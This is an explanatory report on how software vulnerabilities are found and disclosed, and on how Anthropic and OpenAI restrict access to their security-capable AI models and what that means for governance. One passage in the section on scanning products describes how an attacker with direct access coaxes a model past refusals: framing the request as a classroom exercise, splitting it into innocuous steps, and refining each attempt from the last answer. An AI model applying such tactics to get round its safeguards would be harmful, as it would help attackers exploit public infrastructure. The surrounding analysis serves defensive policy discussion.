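# How the security of public infrastructure came to depend on a few private AI developers, and what that means for governance

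## How software flaws are found and fixed, and what AI developers now control

Bank payments, telephone networks, power grids and hospital records all run on software, and all software contains errors. Some of these errors are flaws, or vulnerabilities, that let someone do what the software should not allow, such as reading another person's records or taking control of a machine. Finding flaws before criminals and hostile states do, and then removing them, has long been slow work that needs rare skills. On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could do much of the work of finding flaws without human help, and gave it only to organisations it chose. Anthropic, like OpenAI and Google, is an AI developer, a company that trains and runs its own large AI models. Since then, a few AI developers have made decisions about repairing public infrastructure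 that software makers, volunteers and governments used to make among themselves.

### The life of one flaw

Suppose a household has an ordinary internet router. The company that sold it wrote part of the router's software and took the rest from open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. One borrowed component gives a network address to each phone or laptop that joins. The joining device sends an identifier, and the component copies it into a slot in memory that holds 32 characters, but doesn't check its length first. If a device sends 300 characters, the extra ones overwrite whatever is next to the slot, and the router usually crashes. But an attacker who chooses the extra characters carefully can make the router run commands that redirect the household's traffic.

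The flaw is invented, but it closely resembles a real one. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of flaws that its models have found, including one in dnsmasq, a component of many home routers, in which an oversized identifier overflows memory.

The person who notices the missing check might work for the router company or a security firm, or might be a student working unpaid in their spare time. The flaw is a zero-day, meaning that attackers can use it before the software's maker has a fix. The finder first confirms the flaw by sending an overlong identifier to a router on their desk and watching it crash, then writes privately to the component's maintainer, the person who looks after it, often as a volunteer.

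In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the software's maintainer privately and publishes it after a fix or an agreed delay. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from the CERT/CC coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, explains that a public warning without a remedy can give attackers an advantage until one is available. Because many reports are wrong, the maintainer repeats the finder's test, and then decides how urgent the flaw is. If the maintainer never answers, or if the flaw affects many companies' products, the finder can bring in a coordinator. National cyber agencies provide this service at public expense. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's scheme, described in its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, covers connected home devices as well as industrial and medical ones.

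Our router needs two patches. First, the maintainer, who may be unpaid, adds the length check and releases a new version of the component. The router company then has to build that version into the software of every model it still supports, test it and ship it, at its own cost. SecurityWeek calls the time between the two releases the upstream patch gap. During this gap, the routers remain exposed, and anyone can find the flaw by comparing the corrected public code with the old code.

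At about this point the flaw gets a CVE record, an entry in an international catalogue of publicly known flaws, so that customers, agencies and scanning tools can all refer to the same flaw. Many makers are authorised to issue these records for their own products. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with four other American, Japanese, Dutch and British bodies, recommends a record even for flaws that the maker found itself. Some makers prefer to repair a flaw in a new version without mentioning it. Customers are much slower to install those versions because they see no reason to hurry.

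The router's owner is responsible for installing the patch, which takes time, and may never have opened the settings page. Until the owner or an automatic update installs it, the router remains vulnerable despite the work others did to find and fix the flaw.

### How long a flaw stays secret

A finder can put pressure on a slow maker only by setting a date and publishing the flaw then, whether or not it has been fixed. The best-known version of this approach comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's own products and those of other companies. Its *90+30 policy* gave a maker 90 days to release a patch, and the team published technical details 30 days after the patch so that users had time to install it. If there was no patch by day 90, the team published that day, though a maker who had nearly finished could ask for two more weeks. The deadline was seven days for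 flaws that attackers were already using. In a 2025 trial, the team also began announcing which product was affected within about a week of reporting a flaw, without giving details. Willis (2025), who announced the trial, wanted to shorten the upstream gap by letting companies like our router maker know that a fix was on its way.

These periods are now shrinking. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reported in November 2026 that Google's Project Zero will cut its period to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Project Zero has already dropped the extra month after a patch, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. For flaws Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets 30 days for serious ones and 45 for the rest. Both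 companies justify the change by saying that if one model can find a flaw, somebody else's model probably can too, so flaws stay secret for less time.

*Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) cites an average "time to exploit" of minus seven days, a figure from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. This means that attackers began exploiting flaws, on average, a week before a patch existed. The average covers only exploited flaws, which have historically made up five or six percent of the total, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*.

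Security researchers disagree about whether maintainers can keep up. ITPro quotes Marcus Hutchins, who expects them to burn out and quit, and Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero, who replies that volunteer projects took no more than 30 days to fix each flaw her team reported in 2026, except one that took 31. Her figure is good evidence about how volunteers handle well-prepared reports from one team, but weaker evidence about how they cope when many senders contact them in the same week. The volume is also rising fast. By November 2026, the firm VulnCheck had counted 100,000 new flaws that year, more than double the total for 2025.

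### Who did this work before 2026

Software makers employ people to search their products for flaws before release, and pay for it out of sales. Outside researchers catch some of what those teams miss, and since the 2010s many have earned money from bug bounties. Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* explains that a researcher reports a flaw, and the product's owner pays if it agrees the flaw is genuine. Google paid $17.1 million to more than 700 researchers in 2025, according to the Ukrainian outlet 24tv.ua's *Пользователи сами виноваты*.

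Bounties mostly pay for finding flaws. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund for flaws in widely shared software, spent 80 percent of its money on discovery and 20 percent on repair, according to Clubic's *L'IA menace le gagne-pain des chasseurs de failles*. That split made sense while discoveries were scarce, but chatbots then made it easy to produce reports that only looked like discoveries. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data-transfer tool built into a vast number of devices, told Computer Weekly that more than 15 percent of the reports he received used to describe real flaws, and that in 2025 fewer than 5 percent did. Each false report took volunteers between half an hour and three hours. Stenberg ended his bounty in January 2026. The Internet Bug Bounty suspended submissions, and on 1 October Google stopped taking product reports for its open-source bounty until the end of the year,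 according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*.

Volunteers did much of the repair, and AI developers have begun to pay for some of it. Clubic reports $12.5 million in funding from Google, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and OpenAI for tools that help maintainers sort reports of flaws. In June 2026 several of the same companies helped found Akrites, a shared emergency response team for important open-source projects, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026).

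Intelligence agencies also look for flaws, and sometimes keep them secret so they can spy on other people's computers. The US National Security Agency (NSA) kept one in Microsoft Windows secret for years. Its exploit (working code that takes advantage of a flaw) leaked in 2017, and the WannaCry attack used it to lock computers in British hospitals two months after Microsoft had released a patch. The US government has an internal review, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to decide which flaws to keep secret and which to report. The NSA also co-wrote the 2026 guide to disclosure.

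### How a general-purpose model searches code

Automated searches for software flaws predate AI models. *OpenAnt* (2026), a paper on an open-source flaw finder, describes the limits of two older methods. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, raises many false alarms. Fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs to see if it crashes, takes a lot of equipment and tends to catch narrow classes of error.

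A language model works more like a human reviewer. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure at Anthropic. Researchers put a program and its source code on a machine with no internet connection and give the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. The model first ranks every file from 1 to 5. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that reads raw data from the internet gets a 5. The file in our router that takes in identifiers from strangers' phones would also get a 5. Separate copies of the model then examine separate files, starting with the highest-ranked. Each copy reads the code, guesses where it might fail, and runs the program to test the guess. If the guess is wrong, it tries another. It then either reports that it found nothing or writes up the flaw with a working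 demonstration. A fresh copy judges whether the reported flaw is real and matters, and human specialists check the most severe findings again.

One of their examples shows what reading adds. FFmpeg, a library that a great many video services use, divides each picture into slices and keeps a table of which slice owns which block. In that table the number 65,535 also serves as the mark for "no owner". Real video has a handful of slices per picture, so the two meanings never meet. But an attacker can build a picture with 65,536 slices; one of them then gets the number 65,535, the program takes empty space for a neighbouring block, and it writes outside its own memory. The flaw had been there for 16 years. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times, by the count in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), because random files almost never contain such a picture. A reader who knows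 what the number stands for can see the clash. (Carlini and colleagues do not rate this flaw as critical, and doubt that anyone could build a working attack on it.)

The search is cheap compared with expert labour. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost under $20,000 and found dozens of flaws, including one that was 27 years old. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

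Reviewing, reporting and patching flaws have not sped up as much as finding them. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's dashboard showed 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 percent of those. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, most of which had not been through outside review, and had patched 629 of the flaws, as far as Anthropic knew. Models can also write patches, but less reliably than they find flaws. TechRadar cites a test by the security company 1Password in which about half of AI-written patches left at least one existing line of attack open.

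### Why developers restrict the skill

The finder of the router flaw proved it by crashing a router, and an attacker would want to know exactly how. Mythos Preview's security ability came with general progress in writing code and reasoning about it, without specific training for security work. The same progress made it better at both repairing and exploiting flaws. In one test, Anthropic's researchers gave models flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already patched. Anthropic's previous best model built a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an attack in the evening and had one by morning.

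The second half of this skill, building exploits, worried the company most. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives it as a main reason for withholding the model from the public, especially the ability to join several flaws into a complete attack. Developers limit access to such abilities in two ways. They add safeguards, which are training and filters that stop a model from answering dangerous requests but sometimes block harmless ones. They also run restricted-access programmes, which give vetted users a model, or a less limited version of it, that the public cannot have. Anthropic's Project Glasswing was the first large programme of this kind.

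Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, and they cite fuzzing as the precedent. People feared fuzzing would help attackers, and it did somewhat, but it is now a standard defensive tool. The precedent fits only in part, because anyone could download a good fuzzer, so a volunteer in any country had the same one as a large company. With a restricted model, defenders outside the programme have the same flaws in their software as those inside, but weaker tools for finding them. Just Security adds that restriction helps only temporarily, since other developers will reach the same level.

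### When use of a supplier becomes dependence

Public infrastructure depended on private technology companies long before it depended on AI developers. Banks and ministries run Microsoft's software and rent computers from Amazon and Google. Buying from companies is normal and usually harmless, but failures can spread widely. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

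Dependence here means reliance on a supplier whose service would be damaging to lose and slow to replace. The test is how much worse the next-best tool is and how long a switch would take. A bank that uses a model to summarise customers' letters is only an ordinary user, because several rivals do the job about as well and switching takes days. A telephone company that stages attacks on its own network with a lightly restricted model would find it harder to switch, because the next-best tool may refuse the work and a rival developer will want to vet the company first. At Anthropic, vetting takes a few days for defensive tasks and can take a few weeks for simulated attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). After that, the staff still have to rebuild their procedures around another model.

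Whether a customer has a fallback depends on the task as well as the customer. Anthropic lets ordinary users of its public models look for flaws in source code they own and patch known flaws, so a firm that needs only this can fall back on those models. A grid operator that has to show that an attack on a running control system would succeed may not have a fallback.

Losing a flaw-finding model also does less immediate harm than losing a cloud service. A cloud failure stops payments within the hour, but a bank that loses the model can still process payments, and its software is as safe as it was the day before. The harm builds up later, if attackers with comparable models find flaws the bank can no longer look for. The harm from having a weaker tool therefore depends on what attackers have, and it can change in a month without the bank doing anything. Just Security makes this argument about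 governments, saying that one that does not examine its own systems with the strongest models should expect somebody else to do it.

### Four decisions

Most older tools were available to anyone, or to anyone who could pay. Anthropic now sorts applicants for its strongest model into tiers. For work on the most sensitive systems, such as telephone networks and transfers between banks, it reviews each applicant together with the US government. Just Security criticised the early programmes for leaving too much to individual companies' judgment, and reported that European allies were asking why a private American firm should decide a matter of their national security.

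AI developers now also choose some of the code that is examined first. Software makers used to start with their own products, and bounty hunters went where the rewards were. Organisations with access to a restricted model still use it on their own systems. For open-source software that no member of a programme has taken on, the AI developer's staff choose which projects to examine and which of the tens of thousands of possible flaws a human should check. Anthropic puts the most severe first, so a modest flaw in a component that only cheap routers use could wait a long time.

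Since September 2026, European law has required makers to report flaws under active attack within 24 hours, but AI developers that find flaws write their own rules on whom to tell and when. Anthropic publishes deadlines but reserves the right to depart from them. It agrees on a pace with maintainers before sending large batches of reports, to avoid overwhelming volunteers. It also acknowledges that it and its contractors have confirmed many flaws that nobody has yet had the capacity to report. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) commits to no fixed timetable. OpenAI usually waits for the maker's consent before publishing, but may inform government agencies in any country without that consent. OpenAI also states that the policy gives no one any rights, so a router company that heard of a flaw too late could not base a claim on it.

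Finally, the developer decides what to charge for continued service, which tasks its filters block, what records it keeps, and whether the model stays available. Anthropic's programme for security professionals generally requires customers to let the company retain data so that it can watch for misuse. An infrastructure operator's data may describe its own weak points. A government can sometimes overrule the developer. *Policy Pulse* reported that in June 2026 the US government used its export-control powers to recall a successor model, Mythos 5, worldwide, three days after Anthropic released it to vetted defenders.

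## Project Glasswing and Trusted Access for Cyber: companies choose who may use the models

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for Claude Mythos Preview, began on 7 April 2026 with more than 40 organisations that the company did not name and eleven that it did: Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. All eleven have their headquarters in the United States. Two months earlier OpenAI had started Trusted Access for Cyber, which was meant instead to admit people who proved who they were. In practice both companies now check identities for their lower tiers and choose customers case by case for the top tier.

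### How Anthropic chose its first partners

Anthropic withheld the model because the company had no safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous answers, and it wanted to try new ones on a weaker model first. In the meantime, the partners would search their own products and open-source code for flaws they could repair before other developers built equally strong models.

Many partners had already used the model for several weeks by then. Anthropic did not publish how it had picked them. Volunteer maintainers could apply through an existing scheme for open-source projects, but the announcement contained no application form for companies, so they asked privately. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, organisations spent the next two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

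The partners paid little at first. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, and set a price for afterwards of $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million it generates. (A token is a fragment of text, on average a little shorter than a word.) It also donated $4 million in cash, with $2.5 million going through the Linux Foundation to two open-source security projects, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Credits pay for searches, which produce more reports of flaws, while cash can pay a maintainer to deal with the reports. Repair was already slower than discovery, so offering up to $25 in credits for every dollar of cash seems an odd balance, even though partners can also use credits to draft patches.

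Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might be best placed to run this work in the medium term. As of December, Anthropic still decides who gets access, together with the US government for the most sensitive tier.

### The June expansion and the 100-million test

Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Many of them worked in power, water, healthcare, communications or hardware, which the first group had barely covered. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before starting. Anthropic said that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

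A test of this kind favours suppliers over users. The volunteer who maintains the address component in our invented router would pass easily, because many companies' routers contain it. The router company, with perhaps a few million customers, probably would not, and neither would a regional hospital. Favouring suppliers makes sense because one repair at the source can reach every customer of every company that uses the code, provided they install it. It does much less for an organisation that runs its own unusual software. If a water utility wrote its control system in-house twenty years ago, no supplier will find the flaws in it. Anthropic did not publish how it chose the 100 million figure, or which members fell short of it.

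Anthropic also did not name the new members. The Financial Times reported that two of them were NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency ENISA, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). One reason for secrecy is that a public list would tell attackers whose accounts to steal. But without a list, a hospital has to ask the maker of its records system whether anyone has searched the code with Mythos, and nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the members meet the criterion.

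The programme now had about 200 members. In the same announcement, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if that meant only 200,000, Glasswing was reaching about one in a thousand. Reaching the rest would require something close to a general release, but Anthropic acknowledged that it did not have safeguards strong and precise enough for that, and knew of no other developer that did.

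### Why a patch is safer to hand out than the model

A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Fable is the same kind of model, but with filters that at launch sent risky security questions to an older, weaker model. Dianne Penn, who manages products at Anthropic, told Axios that the company had deliberately set the filters conservatively and that they would catch some legitimate work. As a result, about 200 organisations had access to nearly all of the model's security skill, most of which was unavailable to the public.

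Anthropic sought a middle option by putting Mythos 5 inside security products whose users never interact with the model directly, as described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (21 August 2026). Its reasoning depends on what a malicious user can do with each kind of access.

An attacker who can prompt the model directly can keep trying after it refuses to write an exploit. He can call the request a classroom exercise, split the job into ten harmless-looking steps, or paste in an error message and ask for help with it, using each answer to refine his next attempt. If he only has access to a scanning product, he chooses the code to scan, but the product writes the prompt and he doesn't see the model's working. He gets a list of flaws, each with a category, severity, confidence rating and suggested fix, but he can't ask the model to turn one of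 them into an attack.

Claude Security, Anthropic's own scanner, lets customers on the Enterprise plan use Mythos 5 to scan code they own. They can discuss fixes only with whatever model they already had, and a person has to approve every patch. Anthropic is also helping other security companies build Mythos 5 into their products on the same terms.

This lowers the risk without removing it. A suggested patch shows where the flaw is, and a skilled attacker can work backwards from it to an exploit, as with any public fix. The protection also depends on customers following the rule that they scan only their own code, and Anthropic did not explain in the announcement how it checks that. Still, working backwards takes skill and time that a model would otherwise have saved the attacker, so Anthropic's claim that the risk is much lower seems right.

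On the same day, Anthropic set up the Defender Advantage Fund, worth $35 million, for organisations that help open-source maintainers. Like most of the April money, the fund consists of credits for Anthropic's own models. It supports patching existing flaws in widely used projects, automated scanning and patching that other projects can copy, and more ambitious work to make a project resistant to a whole class of attack. Anthropic planned to begin with a few large pilot grants.

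### An application form replaces the list

Until October, a company could get Mythos for its own staff only if Anthropic chose it. On 6 October, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which had covered only its less capable models, and let anyone with a paid account apply. Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, sets out the rules and describes three tiers.

The lowest tier is Defense Access, for work such as analysing malware, responding to break-ins and checking whether a reported flaw is real. The student from the last section, who looks for flaws in their spare time, could apply by showing a passport or other photo ID, perhaps taking a live selfie, and describing their work. Anthropic aims to reply within two days. Organisations must also attest to some basic account security, and this requirement becomes stricter on 15 December.

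Red Team Access is for organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission. Individuals cannot have it, and each organisation is limited to 75 users. A testing firm can qualify with a single credential in its own name, such as the authority to issue CVE records or recent credit for finding a flaw. A small firm without such a credential must have been registered for at least a year, employ two or more testers with recognised certificates, have public information about its services, and produce a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past twelve months. Every organisation in this tier must also attest that it runs background checks and controls its staff's devices. The target for a decision is two weeks, but demand was making reviews take longer in late 2026.

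Specialized Access covers tests on systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks. It has a limit of 25 users and no target time. An applicant must show that it has authority to test such systems, which running a power grid does not establish by itself, and list what it cannot do with Red Team Access. Glasswing's members entered this tier automatically and need no new approval for current models. A company that Anthropic picked in April, by a rule it never published, therefore already has the kind of access that a new applicant must justify task by task.

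Some uses, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data, are banned in every tier. Approved users can also expect some refusals of permitted work, because Anthropic is still adjusting the filters.

On 9 November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 to organisations in its verification programmes. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that it is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2, with different safeguards. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, less than a third of the price Anthropic set for Mythos Preview in April, so for most applicants approval is now a bigger obstacle than price. Among the new users is Data Ingenious, an email and internet company in Jaipur, India, the sort of company that would have had little chance of access in June. The Tech Portal reported the company's announcement and noted that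 it had not disclosed its tier or what it had examined so far.

### The November pause on public releases

The gap between vetted users and everybody else may now widen again. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models (the most capable ones) and delayed some launches. He said the company's misuse filters, called classifiers, were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause will last until the classifiers improve, and Amodei set no end date.

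He announced another delay in the same essay. Anthropic has also moved the early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The release pause, which affects who may use a model that already exists, matters more for defenders than this six-week delay in building the next one.

Fable differs from Mythos only in its filters, so if the filters are too weak for the next model, Anthropic can't make a Fable version of it. It could still give a Mythos version to vetted customers, and in the terms of its verification programme it promises them new models as they appear. If it does that during the pause, a hospital with an ordinary account will fall one model behind a bank in the programme, even though neither did anything to cause the gap.

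### OpenAI's rule: prove who you are

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (5 February 2026) starts from the problem that a request to find the flaws in "my code" reads the same whether the code belongs to the user or to a company the user plans to attack. A filter that sees only the request has to refuse both users or help both. OpenAI therefore sought more information about the user. Individuals could verify their identity and meet fewer refusals, while teams that wanted more access could express interest in an invitation-only tier. The company also offered $10 million in credits for defensive work.

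A week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI argued in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It preferred to use clear, objective criteria and identity checks like those banks run on new customers, and it wanted to automate them over time. It was extending its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber with major names* that the first participants ranged from security researchers to large companies.

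The same announcement introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's main model trained to refuse less security work and to help users take apart finished software without its source code. An identity check was not enough to get access to this model, which OpenAI first offered to a limited number of vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI models, noticed that anyone who wanted the best tools still had to fill in a separate application form, and he did not think this was very different from what Anthropic was doing. He was right about the top tier, and the two companies' approaches have since become more alike.

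OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of access that existed by May. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with its normal safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals, so they could use it to review code, sort reports of flaws and analyse malware. A smaller group that protected critical infrastructure got GPT-5.5-Cyber for simulated attacks. OpenAI trained this version mainly to refuse fewer requests and did not expect it to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5, so the top level mainly controlled who had permission to use abilities the ordinary model largely had already. Members who used the most permissive models also had to use phishing-resistant logins.

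Later that month, OpenAI put the three levels under a new name, Daybreak. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* lists Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks among the companies already taking part. All three had been on Anthropic's list in April.

### What an identity check buys

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates on all the leading models. OpenAI responded by dividing Daybreak into two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends that most defenders use Daybreak Blue, which adjusts the safeguards on general-purpose models. Daybreak Red adds models specially trained for security work, which at the time meant GPT-5.6-Cyber.

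OpenAI tested its models on requests for advanced work, such as joining several flaws into one attack or getting past a login. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the general-purpose model, completed 1.5 percent of them with normal safeguards and 2 percent under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 percent under Daybreak Red.

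Passing the identity check therefore changed almost nothing for this kind of work. The test left out the everyday defensive tasks that Blue exists to serve, so it does not show how useful Blue is for them. It does show what OpenAI still restricts after the check, and individuals cannot apply for Red.

The requirements grew stricter as the models improved. From 1 September, individual Daybreak users needed a hardware security key, a small device that proves a login is genuine, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model*. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it rated "Critical", the highest cyber risk level on its own scale. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reported that selected Red customers would get it first and the rest over the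 coming weeks. OpenAI also backed a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with little money.

OpenAI's programme has moved far from its February design. Under the present terms, Daybreak Blue gives verified users fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and older models, but only Daybreak Red reduces refusals on the newest ones, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Red does not include GPT-6 Cyber, which needs separate approval. Neither a contract nor a purchase guarantees access. OpenAI considers identity, risk and intended use, and also the applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That last judgement can't be automated like a passport check, and it clearly favours applicants who already have a large reach, which makes it fairly similar to Anthropic's criterion of 100 million people.

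Since April, the two companies have in some respects swapped positions on access for individual researchers. In April, OpenAI was admitting thousands of independent researchers, while Anthropic gave access to a list of large organisations. As of December, a researcher who passes Anthropic's identity check can use Mythos 5.2, its strongest security model, for defensive tasks, while one who passes OpenAI's check gets OpenAI's newest models only with the same safeguards as everyone else. The difference this makes in daily work is harder to judge, because Anthropic has not published completion rates by tier to compare with OpenAI's.

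### The two programmes compared

The table draws on the terms that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for applicants, and on the announcements above.

| | Anthropic: Glasswing, then the Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI: Trusted Access for Cyber, now Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Glasswing: an attack could be catastrophic, and for most members could affect over 100 million people. Since October: type of work, identity and account security, with more evidence for higher tiers | Identity and trust checks, risk, intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen security more widely |
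| Individuals | Lowest tier only | Blue only |
| Numbers admitted | About 50 in April and 200 in June. Nothing published for the October programme | "Thousands" of professionals, with no figures by tier |
| Numbers refused | Nothing published | Nothing published |
| Reasons for decisions | General factors. No published reasons for individual decisions | General factors. No published reasons for individual decisions |
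| Appeal | None published. Applicants may reapply after seven days | None published |
| Monitoring | Anthropic keeps Mythos data for 30 days by default and people review what its filters flag, with exemptions for some customers | Monitoring for misuse. Approval brings no exemption from data retention. Extra checks on GPT-6 Cyber |
| Price | Mythos Preview: $25 in and $125 out per million tokens. Mythos 5.2: $8 and $40 | None in the access terms |
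| Revocation | Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees a breach of its policies | No procedure in the access terms |

The row on appeals matters most to applicants whom a company rejects by mistake. They can reapply to Anthropic after a week with better evidence, but Anthropic also judges the second application. OpenAI directs users to its support staff when a filter blocks an obviously defensive request, but it offers no equivalent for a failed application.

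Anthropic's best explanation of its refusals was in the October text of its *Cyber Verification Program*, which it has since replaced. That text listed factors that might count against an organisation, including two that an applicant could hardly change. One was the legal environment, including the risk that somebody might compel the organisation to share its access. The other was its customers, because Anthropic would be more cautious with a firm that mainly served armed forces, intelligence agencies or the police. The current page, rewritten to include Mythos 5.2, describes the necessary evidence in far more detail but omits this list. A firm that now fails on one of these grounds could spend weeks collecting certificates that don't affect the decision.

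An organisation can also lose access abruptly without misusing the models. If it exceeds the user limit for its tier on Anthropic's developer platform, all its workspaces lose their special access until it is back under the limit. Every administrator counts towards the total.

### The dispute over private selection

*Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026), published three days after Glasswing began, quoted Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab. Whatever the right decision was, Iwry was struck by how much everyone now relied on a few private actors who are not publicly accountable. His point holds even if Anthropic chose well. A bank supervisor who refuses a licence has to act under a law, and a court can usually review the decision, but a security firm that does not get access to Mythos has no comparable protections.

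Both companies defend how they choose users, but neither lets a refused applicant take the decision to an outside reviewer. OpenAI argues that objective criteria leave less to anyone's judgement, which is a fair answer for the lower tier. Anthropic consulted the US government before the launch, and the two review the most sensitive applications together. That involves a public authority, but only an American one, and a Danish grid operator has no vote in the US and no obvious way to complain.

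The companies' best argument for restriction is that defenders can repair the worst flaws first if they get a new model a few months before attackers have anything similar. Glasswing's partners used their head start to find more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and Anthropic reported that Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox. But the argument fails if attackers already have tools that are good enough.

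AISLE, a security firm, showed that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could detect several of the flaws that Anthropic had advertised, including old ones. But its researchers already knew where the flaws were and gave the models only the relevant pieces of code. Spencer Whitman of the security company Gray Swan told Nolan that the hard part is finding the weak point among millions of lines and then proving that it matters, and Mythos did both without help. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security thought that smaller models could come close to matching Mythos if skilled people built the right tools around them. This evidence suggests that in April, restricting access did little to hinder a well-staffed intelligence service but more to hinder an ordinary criminal. Some people also gained access to Mythos without authorisation.

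The advantage was also bound to shrink. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months, and feared that some would release them without safeguards. OpenAI already has a comparable model and also restricts access to it. If another developer released one without restrictions or safeguards, the advantage would end for everybody.

In April, many open-source developers argued instead from the same facts that every defender should have the best tool at once, including those Anthropic had not picked, because the flaws were there and attackers would find them anyway. But attackers would have got the tool on the same day, and repairs take longer than attacks. Maintainers were already receiving reports faster than they could patch, and thousands more people searching for flaws would have added to the backlog. The argument is much stronger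 for people who would repair what they find, such as maintainers searching their own projects, and it is hard to see what Anthropic gained by making so many of them wait until October.

Early access could also affect competition among security companies. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had early access to both developers' best models. Axios described the two developers as the industry's kingmakers, and suggested watching whether firms with access would begin to build products that others could not match. The developers point to their help for smaller organisations, including credits for open-source work, subsidies for poor utilities and a tier for individuals. They also let security companies build the models into products that anyone can buy. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes one such scheme, whose partners include Accenture, IBM and the big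 accounting firms. A small hospital may well be safer with such a product, but it then gets the model through a large supplier, which strengthens that supplier.

Restriction can also be good business. Axios observed in June that selective access let both developers keep dangerous capabilities from criminals while still charging for them, at a time when both were considering going public. Some analysts called the whole approach marketing. The November pause is some evidence against that, because a company loses sales when it withholds its best product from most of its customers, and Anthropic did so within weeks of its stock market debut. Amodei has long argued that responsible conduct also attracts staff and customers. He calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) and wants competitors to feel the pressure. On his account, safety decisions are meant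 to benefit the company too. Outsiders therefore cannot tell the two motives apart, which is a reason to have someone else check the decisions.

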